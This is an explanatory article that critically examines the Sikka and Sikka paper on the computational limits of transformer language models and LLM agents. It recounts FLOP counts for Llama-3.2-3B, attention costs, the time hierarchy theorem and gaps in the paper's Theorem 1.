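# The Sikka Paper's Computational-Complexity Argument on the Limits of LLM Agents

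## The paper, its claim and the ideas it relies on

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce more text one small piece at a time. Companies also use them to run agents, systems that book travel, move money or write software with little human supervision. *Hallucination Stations: On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), by Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka, is a six-page paper on what such systems cannot do. It draws on computational complexity theory, which studies how many steps a problem takes to solve. Sikka and Sikka argue that a language model performs a set amount of arithmetic for a prompt of a given length, so it must fail at tasks that need more. They conclude that any agent running on the model must fail at those tasks too, including an agent whose job is to check another agent's work.

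### Publication and reception

Vishal Sikka founded and runs Vianai Systems, an AI software company in San Francisco. Before that he was chief technology officer of SAP, the German software company, and then chief executive of Infosys, the Indian IT services firm. He has a doctorate in computer science from Stanford, where his teachers included John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field of AI. His son and co-author, Varin Sikka, lists Stanford as his affiliation. In the acknowledgements they thank the Stanford philosopher John Etchemendy and the personal computing pioneer Alan Kay, among others, for advice and criticism. Both men also advised Vianai around its launch in 2019.

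Sikka and Sikka posted the first version on arXiv, a server where researchers share papers before peer review, on 10 July 2025, and revised it on 11 and 15 July. In a comment on the entry, they wrote that the paper was "to be submitted to AAAI-26 after reviews", meaning the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. There is no good evidence that it appeared there. The arXiv entry lists no publication. A machine-generated summary, Paper Notes' *Hallucination Stations*, is headed "AAAI 2026" but gives no volume or page numbers. The conference proceedings do contain a paper on a similar theme, *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2026), by Wang, Shi and colleagues, and it would be easy to confuse the two.

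The paper received little attention outside the field for half a year. Then, in January 2026, Steven Levy featured it in Wired, and other outlets picked it up from him. Futurism ran Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. Landymore noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed, described the level of complexity at which models fail as "pretty low", and repeated what Vishal Sikka had told Wired about agents: "There is no way they can be reliable." Sikka had also agreed with his interviewer that people should forget about agents running nuclear power plants.

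Gizmodo's headline was "AI Agents Are Poised to Hit A Mathematical Wall, Study Finds", but the word "wall" does not occur in the paper. Grace (2026), in *AI and Hitting a Math Wall*, quoted a passage from the Gizmodo article, whose writer interpreted the research as putting "a much lower ceiling" on agents than AI companies like to acknowledge.

Vishal Sikka's claim in the Wired interview was narrower than the headlines. He said the limit applies to "a pure LLM", and that engineers can overcome it with other components around the model. Amit Zavery of ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, made a similar argument about his company's agents, according to Briefly's *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience*, an extract from a report in The Register. He said these agents rely less on an LLM than the ones the Sikkas had in mind, so the conclusions do not apply to them.

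### Tokens, passes and agents

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Sikka and Sikka give the example of "walked", which splits into "walk" and "ed". Each model has a vocabulary, a fixed list of the tokens it can use, and it receives a user's prompt as a string of N tokens from that list.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A pass is one run of the network over its input. At the start of a pass, the network replaces each token with a list of d numbers, where d, the width, is the same for every token. The lists then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from other tokens' lists to a token's list, so the list for "bank" is different after "river" than after "savings". A second step changes each list separately.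 After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses the scores to pick the one token that the pass produces.

To produce a sentence, the software adds each new token to the end of the input and runs the network again, until a special token marks the end of the response. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes two stages in practice. The model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores some of the intermediate results. It then produces the output tokens one by one, looking up the stored results each time instead of recomputing them.

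The feature of this design that matters most for the Sikkas' argument is that a single pass of a transformer has no loop that keeps going until the job is done. An ordinary program can contain such a loop. A program that looks for a factor of a large number, for instance, may try one candidate after another, and it takes longer when the smallest factor is big. A transformer uses the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one, so two prompts of equal length require the same amount of arithmetic in a single pass.

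An agent puts a model like this inside a larger program. The program gives the model a goal, reads its output as an instruction (such as to run a search or pay a bill), carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. *AI & Humans* (2026), an essay on working with such systems, distinguishes agents from chatbots by saying that "agentic AI acts and achieves goals". Sikka and Sikka list uses that companies already promote, from booking hotels and filing taxes to managing industrial equipment. They worry about agents in particular because acting wrongly can do more damage than producing incorrect text.

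### Counting steps

Time complexity is the way the number of steps in a computation grows with the size of the input. Computer scientists usually care more about the growth than the exact count, because growth decides what happens when the input gets large. Suppose three methods take n, n² and n³ steps on an input of size n:

| Steps | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| n | 10 | 1,000 |
| n² | 100 | 1,000,000 |
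| n³ | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The input is now 100 times larger. The second method takes 10,000 times as many steps, and the third takes a million times as many. A computer that does a billion steps a second would still finish the n³ method in one second at n = 1,000. Exponential growth is much faster. The value of 2ⁿ is only 1,024 at n = 10, but at n = 1,000 it is a 302-digit number, and no computer will ever take that many steps.

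Big-O notation describes this kind of growth without the constant factors and smaller terms. A step count f(n) is O(n²), read "order n squared", if there is some constant c such that f(n) is at most c·n² for every n beyond a certain point. For example, a method that needs 3n² + 50n steps is O(n²), because once n reaches 50, 50n is at most n² and the total is at most 4n². Since c can be arbitrarily large, the notation is a poor guide to step counts on small inputs. A step count of 1,000·n² grows more slowly than n³ but is higher at every input size below 1,000.

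Big-O gives an upper bound, which is a number of steps that is enough to complete a task. Anyone who writes down a working method has shown one. A lower bound is a number of steps below which no method can succeed. It is usually much harder to establish, because one has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

A familiar method can take far more steps than a problem requires. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, but the sum also equals 1,000 × 1,001 ÷ 2, or 500,500, which takes only one addition, one multiplication and one division. Sometimes the upper and lower bounds are equal. Finding the largest of n numbers by comparing them in pairs takes n − 1 comparisons, and fewer can't be enough, because every number except the largest has to lose at least one comparison before anyone can rule it out.

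To prove that a machine cannot do a task, one needs an upper bound on the steps the machine can take that is smaller than a lower bound on the steps the task requires.

N, the length of the prompt in tokens, can differ from n, the size of the problem the prompt describes. If a user asks for the shortest round trip through 20 cities and supplies the distance between each pair, n is 20, but the prompt has to contain 190 distances (20 × 19 ÷ 2), so N is at least 190. N can also be much smaller than n. For example, a request to multiply together all the whole numbers from 1 to a million fits in a couple of dozen tokens.

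### What counts as a hallucination

People who work on language models generally use "hallucination" for false or nonsensical output presented as fact. Sikka and Sikka use roughly that meaning in their abstract, which refers to "spurious, factually incorrect or nonsensical" information, but they use the word more broadly in the discussion after their theorem. They write that the response to some prompts is bound to be wrong, while the response to others may happen to be right even though the model did not carry out the task correctly, and they count both as hallucinations.

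Suppose someone shows a model a route through 20 cities and asks whether it is the shortest. A model that answers "no" without comparing any routes will often be correct, because most routes are not the shortest, but its answer is still a hallucination in the Sikkas' sense. Their conclusion that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" on some task is therefore about how the model arrives at its answer, which may be correct.

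In the NDTV interview *Best Way To Predict Future Is To Invent It*, Vishal Sikka went further than the paper. He said that a model asked who Barack Obama's father was does not know who Obama is or what a father is, and only works out which word is most likely to come next. He concluded that "every response from an LLM is a hallucination" in that sense. The paper's argument concerns tasks that require more computation than the model performs, and does not depend on this broader claim.

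### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the reasoning of Sikka and Sikka runs like this:

1. A model does a fixed amount of computation for a prompt of a given length. The authors put the cost of producing one token at O(N²·d), or roughly N²·d floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and the like), whatever the prompt is about.

2. Some tasks need more computation than that. The authors' examples include listing every string of a certain length, multiplying large matrices and finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. They add that one can make up a case to defeat any given model: count the operations it performs on a prompt, then write a prompt that tells it to perform more.

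3. The model therefore cannot carry out those tasks correctly, since nobody can finish in fewer steps a task that requires some minimum number. Whatever text comes out is a hallucination in the broad sense. This is the paper's Theorem 1, which the authors rest on a result that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965.

4. Agents that run on the model fail at the same tasks. Any task for an LLM can equally be a task for an agent, the authors argue, and people can easily give agents work that goes beyond O(N²·d).

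5. Agents also fail when they check other agents' work on such tasks. Suppose one agent solves a problem that takes n³ steps or more and a second agent has to verify the solution. The second agent has the same limit as the first, and the authors hold that a reliable check would in general take at least as many steps as the problem itself. They add that checking is often harder than solving: to confirm that a route is the shortest, one has to rule out all the others.

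One obvious objection to the first step is that a model can do more computation before it answers. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, are trained to generate many intermediate tokens first, and each token requires another pass through the model. Sikka and Sikka address this near the end of the paper and say their intuition is that it doesn't help, because the basic operation still does the same amount of computation and a single reasoning step may need more. They also think the number of tokens available for reasoning is far too small for many tasks. They leave a rigorous treatment to later work, and advise "extreme care" before using LLMs for problems that demand accuracy or are more than trivially complex.

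## How much computation a transformer does for a prompt

The Sikkas' figure of N²·d operations, for N tokens and a width of d, covers only one part of the network, and that part accounts for most of the computation only when the prompt is very long. For a short prompt, such as the example they measured, almost all of the arithmetic happens in the rest of the network.

### One pass, step by step

Computation is usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Most of a transformer's FLOPs come from multiplying lists of numbers by weight matrices, which are tables of numbers set during training. Multiplying one token's list of d numbers by a d × d matrix gives d new numbers, each requiring d multiplications and about d additions. That takes about 2·d² FLOPs for one token and about 2·N·d² for all N tokens.

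Each layer does the following:

1. It multiplies every token's list by three matrices to get three new lists, the query, the key and the value. Queries and keys are for matching tokens with each other, and the value is the information that one token can pass to another. The cost is proportional to N·d².
2. It compares every token's query with every token's key, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. There are N² pairs at 2·d FLOPs each, so this takes 2·N²·d.
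3. It converts each token's scores into shares that add up to 1, a step called softmax. The cost is proportional to N², without the factor d.
4. It adds up the value lists for each token, weighted by those shares. This takes another 2·N²·d.
5. It multiplies the result by a fourth matrix and then puts each token's list through a few larger matrices, the feed-forward step. The cost is again proportional to N·d².

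*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022), which the Sikkas cite for their formula, counts steps 2 to 4 the same way.

One layer therefore takes about 4·N²·d + c·N·d² FLOPs, where c depends on the sizes of the matrices. The model repeats this in every layer, then multiplies by one more matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. Big-O notation omits the 4, the c and the number of layers because they are fixed for a given model, which leaves O(N²·d + N·d²).

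Sikka and Sikka also give this longer expression, but then drop N·d². They acknowledge that N can be smaller than d but expect it to be much larger in general, and they point out that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accept prompts of a million tokens. Dropping the term is right as a statement about growth, because if d stays the same and N keeps rising, the N² term eventually exceeds N·d². The prompt length at which this happens depends on the constants that big-O leaves out.

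### The 17-token measurement

Sikka and Sikka tested the claim on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They ran it on two 17-token prompts, one asking for a detailed explanation of renewable energy and the other for a number whose square equals four times its double minus twelve. The model performed 109,243,372,873 FLOPs for each prompt.

The two identical counts support the claim that a prompt's content doesn't change the amount of arithmetic in a pass, but they don't support the formula N²·d. For 17 tokens and a width of 3,072, the formula gives 17² × 3,072, or about 888,000, and the measured count is about 123,000 times larger.

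Counting two FLOPs per weight per token gives a much closer estimate, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition for each token. The model has 3.21 billion weights, so a pass over 17 tokens should take 2 × 3.21 billion × 17, or about 109 billion, FLOPs.

According to the dimensions Meta published, the model has 28 layers, each with about 100.7 million weights in its matrices, and a vocabulary table of 128,256 × 3,072 weights.

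| Part of the pass | Calculation | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight matrices in the layers | 2 × 28 × 100.7 million × 17 | 95.8 billion |
| Scores for the vocabulary | 2 × 394 million × 17 | 13.4 billion |
| Comparing and mixing tokens (steps 2 and 4) | 4 × 17² × 3,072 × 28 | 0.1 billion |

The first two rows add up to 109.228 billion, within 0.02% of the measurement. Both are costs that grow in proportion to N, a kind the Sikka paper drops. The paper keeps the term in the third row, which is less than a thousandth of the total.

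The measurement probably leaves out the third row, most likely because the counting tool did not register steps 2 and 4. Those steps should take 99 million FLOPs, or 53 million if the software skips every comparison with a later token, but only about 16 million FLOPs remain after subtracting those for the weight matrices.

The breakdown also makes clear that the figure is for a single pass. An actual explanation of renewable energy would take hundreds of passes.

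The gap between N²·d and the number of operations a model actually performs matters most to the Sikkas' argument when prompts are short. Suppose a 17-token prompt describes a task that requires 10 million steps. The formula puts this task out of the model's reach, because N²·d is below a million. But the model actually performs about ten thousand times as many operations as the task needs. It may still fail if training has not produced weights that use those operations correctly, but it would not fail because it performs too few of them.

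### When the attention term takes over

The two costs within a layer are equal when 4·N²·d matches the FLOPs for the layer's weight matrices. For this model that means 4 × N² × 3,072 = 2 × 100.7 million × N, which gives N = 16,384. This is a little over five times d, the value the Sikkas compare N with. The ratio is the same for any model whose matrices have these proportions, so in a wider model the costs become equal at a larger N.

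Language models also have a mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Software that skips the masked pairs does about half the comparisons, which moves the crossover to about 33,000 tokens. A typical question to a chatbot is far shorter than either crossover length. The prompt of an agent that has read many documents or a large code base can exceed both. At a million tokens, the attention term would be 30 to 60 times the rest of the computation.

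Speed measurements fit this arithmetic well. oMLX's *Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct*, a benchmark page with results from users, includes a run of the same model on an Apple M4 computer with 32 GB of memory. If masked pairs cost nothing, the work per prompt token should grow as 1 + N/32,768. The table compares that prediction with the measured time per token, taking a prompt of about a thousand tokens as 1:

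| Prompt length | Tokens read per second | Measured time per token | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1k | 558.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4k | 520.3 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| 8k | 470.4 | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| 16k | 391.2 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| 32k | 276.9 | 2.02 | 1.94 |
| 64k | 181.9 | 3.07 | 2.91 |

These timings come from one run on one machine, and speed depends on more than the number of FLOPs. Still, the time per token has barely changed at 4,000 tokens and has doubled by around 32,000. Up to that length, the total time to process a prompt is closer to proportional to N than to N².

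### Stored results and the cost of the next token

Because of the mask, adding a token to the end of the text doesn't change the keys and values of earlier tokens in any layer, so the software can keep them in memory, in what is called the key-value cache. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, describe the cache as a table with an entry for every position and layer. The model writes each entry once and never revises it.

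With a cache, the model processes only the new token, multiplying one list by the weight matrices and comparing one query with the stored keys. The computation within a layer falls from O(N²·d + N·d²) to O(N·d + d²). For the Llama model, the weights account for about 6.4 billion FLOPs per new token, and each stored token adds 4 × 3,072 × 28, or about 344,000. After a 17-token prompt, the next token takes about 6.4 billion FLOPs. Without the cache, the software would run all 18 tokens through the network again, which would take about 116 billion.

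This model keeps 2 × 1,024 numbers in memory per layer for each token. Over 28 layers that makes 57,344 numbers, which take up about 115 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Going from a prompt of 1k tokens to one of 64k should therefore add about 7.4 GB. In the oMLX run, peak memory rose by 7.3 GB, from 2.3 to 9.6 GB. Generation also slowed from 49 tokens a second to 10, because the machine has to read all the stored numbers for every new token.

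Sikka and Sikka describe each output token as the result of an O(N²·d) calculation. With a cache, this description is true of the first token at most. The correction doesn't weaken their case, because the cache only saves the model from recomputing results it already had. Each later token therefore involves less new computation than they assume.

### Whether the quadratic cost is avoidable

Many researchers have looked for versions of attention that need less computation. Some restrict each token to a window of its neighbors, and others use hashing or random projections to estimate the scores. Duman Keles and colleagues noted that all these methods introduce some error and that few guarantee a limit on its size. They asked whether any method could take much less than N² time and still come close to the right result on every input.

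Their answer is no, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true. SETH concerns the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes a logical formula true. Roughly, the hypothesis is that no method is substantially faster in general than trying all 2ⁿ combinations of values for n variables. Nobody has proved it, and it is a stronger claim than the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

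The proof turns another problem into an attention calculation. That problem is to decide, given two collections of N lists of zeros and ones, whether some list from the first and some list from the second never have a 1 in the same place. If SETH holds, no method can do this in substantially fewer than N² steps, once the lists are long enough compared with the logarithm of N. Duman Keles and colleagues first convert the problem into one of deciding whether any pair has at least t ones in common. They then use the lists as queries and keys, and scale the scores so steeply that a single matching pair adds more to the output than N non-matching pairs together. The outputs therefore show whether a match exists. If attention could be computed much faster, the original problem could be solved much faster too, and SETH would be false.

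For standard softmax attention, the result covers exact computation and approximations within a fixed percentage of each output, but not approximations within a fixed absolute error. The same paper also gives a method that replaces the exponential function in softmax with a polynomial. Its running time grows only in proportion to N, but exponentially with the polynomial's degree. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) adds lower bounds for approximate attention, which also depend on SETH.

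The Sikkas' argument doesn't depend on this result. It requires an upper bound on the model's computation, and a proof that attention can't be computed faster gives a lower bound. If a linear-time approximation replaced attention, the model would do less computation per prompt, and the Sikkas' limit would become tighter. The result does show that the N² comparisons are useful, because a single attention step can answer a question that, under SETH, takes any method close to N² steps.

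### Earlier statements of the point

People had already observed that a language model does the same amount of computation on easy and hard questions before the Sikkas wrote. *LLMs and computation complexity*, a post on the forum LessWrong that includes tests of GPT-4, compares two sentences for a model to complete. One is about the richest country in North America and stops at "the United States of". The other has to be completed with the result of applying SHA1, a function that scrambles data into a short code, 500 times in a row. The author argues that the model cannot get the second one right because it does equal work on both. He or she puts the limit on computation at roughly n² for a response of n tokens.

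One commenter objected that a large enough network could contain a circuit for all 500 rounds of SHA1, so the limit depends on the size of the model and of the problem. The same commenter suggested that the arithmetic might be mostly unnecessary for the easy sentence but useful for the hard one. The author accepted that a big enough model could do any of these tasks at small sizes, but doubted that training would ever find the SHA1 circuit, since a slightly wrong version gives completely wrong output and training therefore couldn't improve it step by step. Another commenter replied that any given model has a fixed size, so a hard problem eventually becomes too large for it. These objections also apply to the Sikkas' argument, because an equal number of FLOPs limits what a pass can compute but doesn't show how much of that capacity a particular question uses.

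Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, made the point repeatedly in 2024. In slides for an April talk, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) wrote that models "take constant time per token". They guess at an undecidable question, one of a kind that no program can always answer correctly, as quickly as at a trivial one. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) concluded that a system with this property "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". They proposed a thought experiment in which someone asks a model whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. A search for a proof will end if the theorem follows but may otherwise run forever, while the model will return its yes or no in the usual time. They anticipated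 the reply that the model could reason step by step, and answered that this changes the original prompt.

In March 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that one can calculate the total computation that goes into an answer in advance by multiplying the size of the network by the number of tokens produced (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). By early 2025 the idea was common enough that *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) discussed why a model responds in constant time even to exponential problems, citing Kambhampati for an explanation.

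"Constant" is a simplification in all of these, since attention requires somewhat more computation per token as the text grows. LeCun's version does include the number of tokens in the answer, which the Sikkas' formula lacks.

### How far the computation is fixed

The claim that prompts of equal length take equal computation is true for a single pass of a standard transformer. It is also true for most mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. Which weights they use depends on the token, but the number of weights is normally the same for every token.

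The computation for a whole answer depends on the content of the prompt, because the content affects how many tokens the model writes. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. They wrote that an ordinary model's time depends only on the length of its output, while a reasoning model's time and cost vary with the problem.

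Their test used Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks in a given order. A second version has the same logic but disguises the vocabulary, with actions called "attack" and "feast", for example. A third replaces the names with random strings. On average, o1-preview took 40 seconds per puzzle on the first version, 83 on the second and 111 on the third. The underlying puzzles were equally hard in all three, so the wording alone nearly tripled the time. On the disguised puzzles, the number of hidden reasoning tokens also rose with the length of the shortest solution, but it leveled off for longer solutions, and the authors suspected a cap. The amount of computation in each pass was presumably still fixed, and the model varied the number of passes.

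Other designs change the amount of computation per token. A looped transformer runs its input through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. If the block has p layers and the loop runs L times, the model acts like a network with p × L layers, without additional weights. In Zhou and Lu's construction, L can depend on the length of the input but not on its content, so two prompts of equal length still get equal computation per token, though more than they would without the loop. They prove that a looped model can carry out a given step-by-step computation while writing about 1/L as many tokens as an unlooped one. The length of a looped model's visible reasoning is therefore a poor measure of how much computation it did.

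*Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling* (2024) describes a simpler method, which adds special tokens after a word to give the network more processing time before it answers. The proof of concept added the same number after every word, but the aim is to use them only where a problem is complex. Kambhampati dismissed this family of ideas in his slides, writing that asking a model to "pause" changes nothing because each token still takes constant time. The time per token is constant, but the extra tokens increase the total computation.

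For the amount of computation to depend on a prompt's content, a model needs some way to determine when to stop. One LessWrong commenter mentioned Universal Transformers, which can process some symbols for longer than others, but added that hardly anyone seemed to be using them. *Cognitively Inspired Energy-Based World Models* (2024) proposes a network that rates how plausible a candidate prediction is and keeps revising it until the rating is good enough, so hard tokens get more time than easy ones. LeCun recommended the same approach in his interview, but his system would refine an abstract representation of the whole answer before turning any of it into text.

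## The theorem and its proof

The Sikkas count the operations a model performs. To complete their argument, they must also show that some tasks take more operations than that, and explain why a model must fail at them. Theorem 1 and its proof are meant to do both in a few lines.

### What Theorem 1 states

Theorem 1 states that if a prompt of N tokens includes a computational task "of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n < N", then an LLM, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". The theorem does not define n further, but in the paper's examples n is the size of the problem that the prompt describes.

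The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. In the paper's version, if one function of n grows faster than another, a machine can solve some yes-or-no problems within the larger number of steps but not within the smaller. Sikka and Sikka then conclude that language models will not correctly carry out any task that requires more than O(N²·d) time, including the paper's own examples and infinitely many others.

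The second step is true almost by definition. The hierarchy theorem is there to guarantee that tasks beyond the model's budget exist.

### The time hierarchy theorem

The theorem is about Turing machines, idealized computers that follow a finite set of rules and read and write symbols on one or more unlimited tapes. *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) classifies sequences of zeros and ones by how many steps a machine needs to print the first n digits. It then extends the results to yes-or-no problems.

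Rao (2024) gives the modern version in *Lecture 5*, a set of course notes. DTIME(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some Turing machine solves in O(t(n)) steps on inputs of length n. If r(n)·log r(n) divided by t(n) approaches zero as n grows, then DTIME(t(n)) contains every problem in DTIME(r(n)) and at least one more. Both functions must also be time-constructible, which roughly means that a machine can compute its own time limit without exceeding it.

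For r(n) = n² and t(n) = n³, the ratio is 2·log n ÷ n. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.02 at n = 1,000 and 0.00004 at n = 1,000,000, and it approaches zero as n grows. Some problem can therefore be solved in n³ steps but not in n².

The Sikkas' wording omits the logarithm. The function n²·log n grows faster than n², but the theorem does not separate the two because the ratio stays at 2. The 1965 theorem by Hartmanis and Stearns, which the Sikkas cite, needs a much wider gap. It requires the square of the smaller function, divided by the larger, to come arbitrarily close to zero. A time limit must therefore outgrow n⁴ to be separated from n², and n³ does not, so this theorem is too weak for the separation the Sikkas need. *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* (Hennie and Stearns, 1966) narrowed the gap to a logarithm. The mistake is in the citation and does not affect the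 argument.

The Sikkas also leave out the requirement that the time limit be time-constructible. This omission is harmless too, because ordinary functions such as n² and n³ are time-constructible, but the theorem needs the requirement in general. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin independently proved that for some artificial time limits, machines given exponentially more time cannot solve any new problems.

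### The diagonal argument

The proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. One takes a list and constructs something that differs from every item on it. Here the list contains all programs that run in O(r(n)) steps. Rao's version goes like this:

1. A program's code is a string of symbols, so a program can take code as its input, including its own. A universal machine can run any program from its code. If the program takes T steps, the universal machine takes at most C·T·log T, where C depends on the program but not on the input.
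2. Define a problem f whose inputs are programs. To compute f for a program α, run α on its own code and stop the simulation after t(n) steps, where n is the length of the code. If α has finished by then and answered 0, the value of f is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
3. A machine can compute f in O(t(n)) steps, because the recipe has a time limit built in.
4. Now suppose that some program β computes f faster, in c·r(n) steps. Simulating β takes roughly C·c·r(n)·log r(n) steps. This grows more slowly than t(n), so beyond a certain input length the simulation always finishes in time.
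5. The code of β may be shorter than that. If so, add redundant lines that don't change what the program does until the code is long enough, and call the result β′.
6. Run β′ on its own code. The simulation finishes, so f is 1 if β′ answers 0, and 0 if β′ answers 1. This means β′ gets f wrong, which contradicts the assumption in step 4. No such program exists.

In *Notes on Complexity Theory*, Katz (2011) describes the same construction as a machine that runs another machine for a limited time and rejects whatever that machine accepts. He traces the logarithm in the theorem to the simulation overhead in step 1. On idealized machines that can access any memory location directly, which are closer to real computers, a constant factor of extra time is enough.

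The proof also shows that a fast program fails when its input is its own code plus padding. A language model's code has to include its weights. The weights of Llama-3.2-3B, the model that the Sikkas measured, take up about 6.4 GB at two bytes each. The model accepts at most 131,072 tokens, each one of 128,256 possibilities, so a full prompt can carry about 280 kilobytes of information. Unless someone can compress the weights enormously, the input on which the proof guarantees a wrong answer is more than 20,000 times the size of a full prompt. The model may well get shorter inputs wrong, but the hierarchy theorem does not guarantee that it will.

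### From some problem to a particular task

The hard problem f is a question about how programs behave when they run on their own code. Its existence does not show that multiplying matrices or finding the shortest route through a set of cities takes more than N²·d steps. Showing that would require a lower bound for the specific task, which the hierarchy theorem does not provide.

Theorem 1 specifies tasks "of complexity O(n³) or higher", but O(n³) is an upper bound. Finding the largest of n numbers, which takes n − 1 comparisons, is O(n³) as well as O(n), because n − 1 is less than n³. Taken literally, the theorem implies that a model must hallucinate when asked which of five numbers is the largest.

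The Sikkas presumably mean tasks that need at least on the order of n³ steps, usually written Ω(n³). The wording of their proof, "any task that requires time greater than", supports this reading. But this reading makes the theorem much harder to apply, because one would have to prove for each task that no faster method exists. For several of their examples, the Sikkas give only the running time of a familiar method.

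Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) had discussed tasks that take too long for a language model in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, and were more careful about this. They list problems on which any model that runs in polynomial time must fail, and note what each claim depends on. One problem is deciding whether a statement about whole numbers, addition and order is provable in Presburger arithmetic. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that this can take at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps for a statement of length n, where c is a positive constant, so the claim needs no further assumption. For the subset sum problem (do some of these integers add up to a given total?), Xu and colleagues assume that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved.

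Even a proven lower bound describes how the required time grows as the problem size increases without limit. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that multiplying a time limit by a constant does not change which sequences a machine can compute within it. They also showed that changing a sequence in finitely many places does not change its complexity, because the machine can store the changed digits. Both results make the theory elegant but hard to apply to a real model, which has a fixed number of operations for each prompt length and a maximum prompt length.

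If prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them. A table with the right answer to each would count as a fast solution to any task. Nobody could build it, since there are about 7 × 10⁸⁶ possible prompts of just 17 Llama tokens. But a theorem about how running time grows with input length cannot rule out the table, so it cannot prove that a model with a finite context must fail.

### Cubic tasks against the model's budget

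The condition n < N causes another problem. If n < N, then n³ < N³, and N³ is at most N²·d when N is no larger than the model's width d. Llama-3.2-3B has a width of 3,072, so for any prompt of up to 3,072 tokens, a task that meets the theorem's condition and takes n³ steps fits within the budget the Sikkas assign to the model.

The actual budget is larger, because most of the arithmetic in a pass is in the part that their formula drops. The last column of this table adds the two costs for the Llama model, at 2 × 3.21 billion FLOPs per token for the weights and 4 × 3,072 × 28 × N² for attention:

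| Prompt length N | n³ for the largest n below N | N²·d | FLOPs in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 4,096 | 888,000 | 109 billion |
| 1,000 | 997 million | 3.07 billion | 6.8 trillion |
| 3,072 | 28.96 billion | 28.99 billion | 23 trillion |
| 10,000 | 1 trillion | 307 billion | 99 trillion |
| 131,072 | 2,250 trillion | 53 trillion | 6,750 trillion |

Under the Sikkas' formula, a cubic task can exceed the budget once the prompt is longer than 3,072 tokens. The threshold rises to about 362,000 tokens under the full count, or about 204,000 if the software skips comparisons with later tokens. Both lengths exceed the longest prompt the model accepts.

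These figures assume exactly n³ steps of one operation each. A task with 10·n³ steps would exceed the budget within the model's context. Tasks whose step counts grow faster than n³ exceed it at much smaller n. A task that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 275 billion at n = 38, more than the roughly 251 billion operations in a pass over 39 tokens. The theorem's "or higher" includes such tasks, and the Sikkas' intuition about running out of steps is sound for them.

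The condition also keeps n below N, although the argument requires n to be large. With a 10,000-token prompt, n has to be at least 6,748 before n³ exceeds N²·d. A prompt of the same length about a network of 50 points meets the condition too, but n³ is then only 125,000. The condition also excludes some of the cases that would best support the Sikkas' argument, in which a short prompt describes a huge task, such as multiplying together all the whole numbers from 1 to a million.

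### A prompt that demands X operations

The Sikkas' fallback argument uses a prompt that tells a model to perform X floating-point operations, where X is more than the model performs in response. This argument does not rely on lower bounds.

The proof works for a single pass, as it would for any device that stops after a known number of steps, such as a pocket calculator. But it only shows that the model can't carry out the procedure, and the model's answer may still be correct. Suppose a prompt tells a model to start with 7, multiply by 1 a trillion times and report the result. The model can answer 7 without doing the multiplications. This is a hallucination in the Sikkas' broad sense, but most people would call it a correct answer. To rule out such shortcuts, the proof would need a lower bound on the number of steps that any method takes to find the answer.

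The budget is also easy to raise. Each extra prompt token adds about 6.4 billion FLOPs to a pass of the Llama model, so adding about 140 tokens of filler to a 17-token prompt would raise the budget past a trillion FLOPs, as would generating an answer of about 140 tokens. To keep X out of reach, its author has to set it above the total FLOPs for the longest response that the software permits.

Finally, this task depends on the model. For every model there is some task that it cannot perform but a larger model can. By contrast, no program of any size can solve the hierarchy theorem's problem f within the time limit.

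### Wrong on some inputs

Under the hierarchy theorem, a program solves a problem only if it answers correctly on every input, so one wrong answer is enough for it to fail. Even a program that always answers 0 is right about f on every input where f is 0. According to Theorem 1, however, the model hallucinates in its response to any prompt that contains a task of the right kind.

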